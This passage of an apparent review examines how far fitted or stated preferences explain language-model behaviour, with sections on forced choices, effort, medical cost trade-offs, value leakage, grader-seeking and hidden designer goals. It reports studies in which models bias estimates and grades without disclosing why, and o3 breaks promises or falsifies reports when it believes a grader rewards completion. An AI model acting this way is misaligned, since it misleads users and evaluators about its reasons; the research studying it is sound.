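
To study whether a model's objectives might be hard to correct, Mazeika and colleagues added outcomes in which the model's preference between two things would later reverse. Larger models tended to give lower utility to reversals of their stronger preferences. The researchers note that this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

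### Rankings that depend on the question

The forced choice between "A" and "B" doesn't let the model express indifference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test with the same countries and the same model, GPT-4o. The model again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries on a five-point scale that included that option.

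This is a serious objection to the claim that GPT-4o values lives unequally, but it does not show that the model would treat people equally if it had to choose. The model may have learned in training to answer "no preference" to sensitive questions, and the forced choice may reveal only how it breaks ties. Anyone who uses the fitted utilities to explain a decision should therefore check that the model had to choose in that case too.

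*Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that language models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete situations. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions filtered out weak preferences, so the remaining ones agreed much better with the models' forced concrete choices. When the concrete questions allowed neutral answers, many models kept answering "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

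Prompt wording can also make models appear to differ. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examines an experiment that asked models about the trolley problem. The original prompt asked for advice ("Should I pull the lever?"), always offered "Yes" before "No", and named the scenario without describing it. With a prompt that avoided these flaws, GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning models all gave utilitarian answers 99–100% of the time.

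### Does a preferred outcome affect a model's work?

Even a stable ranking may explain only a model's answers to questions about rankings. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other.

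A panel of language models judged which text was better without seeing the prompts. Zhou and Ackerman also tested three other changes to the prompt:

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first text won, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
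| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference for any model on any task. The appeals to effort show that the models could write better texts and that the judges would notice. Harmful outcomes made the models' work worse, so the models did not ignore the promised outcomes altogether, though they may not have believed in the sponsor.

"This outcome had higher utility for me" can therefore be true of a model's answers without explaining its work. However, Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' stated preferences did match their donation advice and the requests they refused, although the results for task performance were mixed or null.

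*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences fitted to models' answers with the models' choices in games. The comparison uses only the final round, where there are no later moves to plan for, so poor planning cannot explain any difference. Predictions from the fitted preferences were most consistently wrong about how much money the models themselves would end up with. Errors about a partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model.

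### Asking a model for its priorities

A person might ask a model how it weighs one consideration against another. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested models' answers to such questions about medical decisions in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). For each patient, a model could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers separately asked it for the probability that the patient had the disease.

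Suppose a model puts this probability at 20% and still diagnoses the disease instead of ruling it out. Its diagnosis has an 80% chance of being a false alarm, and ruling the disease out would have had a 20% chance of missing it. The choice implies that the model treats a missed disease as at least four times as bad as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues fitted penalties for false alarms, missed diseases and deferrals to many such decisions. They then asked the models what penalties they would use. The table shows how many of each model's decisions were best under each set of penalties.

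| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. But the costs that GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning matched fewer of its decisions than picking one of the three options at random, which would match a third on average. Asking about the costs in a specific case hardly helped, and the answers matched 28.0% of decisions.

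The researchers also tried to correct the models' priorities by telling them which penalties to use. The priorities implied by the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often by too much or too little. They moved away from the target in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Telling a model the true probability of disease should have changed only its beliefs, but the model also began to act as if deferring carried a higher penalty. Correcting a model's prediction can therefore change its apparent objective.

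### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader might look there for the real explanation of the answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reasoning discloses how a model's values affect its answers. In one test, a user asked for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that, because of a bet with a friend, an estimate above a certain threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause, and any other estimate would lead to a donation to a bad cause. Another version swapped the causes. Giraffes have the same number of spots in both versions, so a consistent difference between the estimates must come from the bet.

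Most models showed some bias, but they differed in how openly they reasoned about it. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. According to a summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million spots, then 52.6 million, 48 million and 41 million, and finally answered 36 million. It had described 48 million as its honest answer regardless of how the user framed the question. In another example, where an estimate above 16.5 million would help, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote that it should aim above that threshold, and answered 27 million.

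The explanation "My goal was to give you the most accurate estimate" would hide the donation's influence in the Claude example. That influence would be hard to detect from one answer, but comparing the answers to the two versions of the prompt reveals it because the versions differ only in the suspected cause.

Betley and colleagues found similar effects in more realistic settings. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the AI bubble less likely to burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, its maker, than when the user was considering OpenAI. Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest in this test but rarely said it had affected their estimates. GPT models showed no bias here, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against its maker, Google.

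In another test, coding agents graded a file of answers, each labelled as the work of a particular model, although one model had written them all. The agents gave higher grades to answers attributed to more capable models, and mostly did not disclose that the labels had influenced them. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

These results are not a fair ranking of models, because the researchers developed most of the tests on Claude and a model without bias may have no preference about the outcome. The researchers also describe many of the biases as small. In one exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which points in the opposite direction from Zhou and Ackerman's results.

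### Changing what a model believes about its grader

During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a language model's work. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As with the coin and the end of the level, the two objectives lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

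A model's written reasoning can help tell them apart, but it is incomplete. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. In tests designed to detect this tendency, the models reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30–32% of cases, but their final action was aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes (single attempts at a task), Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor its own reasoning mentioned.

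Højmark and colleagues therefore made the two objectives recommend different actions. Their method works as follows:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a fictional world. In this world, the grader prefers one way of writing Python code, called a list comprehension, and users prefer another, called a for-loop.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the preferences are reversed.
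3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and measure how often each uses comprehensions.
4. They subtract the second copy's rate from the first's. A positive result means that the model tends to follow the grader, and a negative one that it tends to follow users.

The documents have to cover the preferences of both the grader and users, because a model that learned only that the grader liked comprehensions might use them on the assumption that users liked them too. The researchers avoid stating the preferences in the prompt because models may recognise a test. When they did state them in the prompt to GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code in the style that users preferred.

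To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. When the grader-pleasing model was tested on the grader against users, the difference was 81 percentage points in the grader's favour. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, but it means a small difference is poor evidence of which party a model follows.

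They then applied the method to honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded completion | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
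|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewarded roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. A late model that believed the grader rewarded honesty kept its promise 91% of the time. The other copy shows that this honesty depended heavily on what the model thought the grader would reward, although the explanation "My goal was to be honest" would have fitted the 91% record. A similar difference appeared in a task that tempted the models to falsify reports.

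These versions of o3 came from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training, so the figures do not apply to the model OpenAI released. The method also does not show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek approval to avoid having its other goals changed. These two motives could lead to different behaviour once the grader lost its power over the model.

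### The designer's goal behind the agent's

An explanation can be accurate about an agent's objective and still leave out what its designer wanted. Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025), in *Who Am I Dealing With?*, give the example of a recommender system whose stated purpose is to suggest products similar to those the user already likes, while its designer wants the user to spend more money.

In their main example, an operator guides a robot to a flag, and the designer wants the robot to pass some advertisements so the operator sees them. The designer starts the robot facing left and places boxes that narrow a passage on another route. The robot is too wide for the gap, which the operator does not know, so its best route goes past the advertisements.

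The robot could truthfully explain its route by saying "My goal was to reach the flag" or "The other route was worse because I would not have fitted through the gap". But the second answer depends on the boxes being there. Caglar and colleagues add a designer explanation, which first shows that every best route in the current layout passes the advertisements. It then identifies a change the designer could have made, here leaving out the boxes, that would have let the robot take a best route without advertisements. The foil in this explanation is a different environment, whereas the robot's explanation compared two routes through the same one.

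A designer who wants to hide a goal is unlikely to provide such an explanation, so Caglar and colleagues suggest that users could run an independent program. The program needs a guess about the designer's goal and a list of what the designer could have changed. It can show that the boxes lead the robot past the advertisements, but not that anyone put them there for that reason.

The same applies to the recommender. If its utility function includes the shop's profit, an itemised comparison of two products would show how much weight profit had in the choice. If the designer instead removed the cheaper products from the catalogue, the system could truthfully report that it chose the closest match to the user's tastes, and the comparison would not mention profit.
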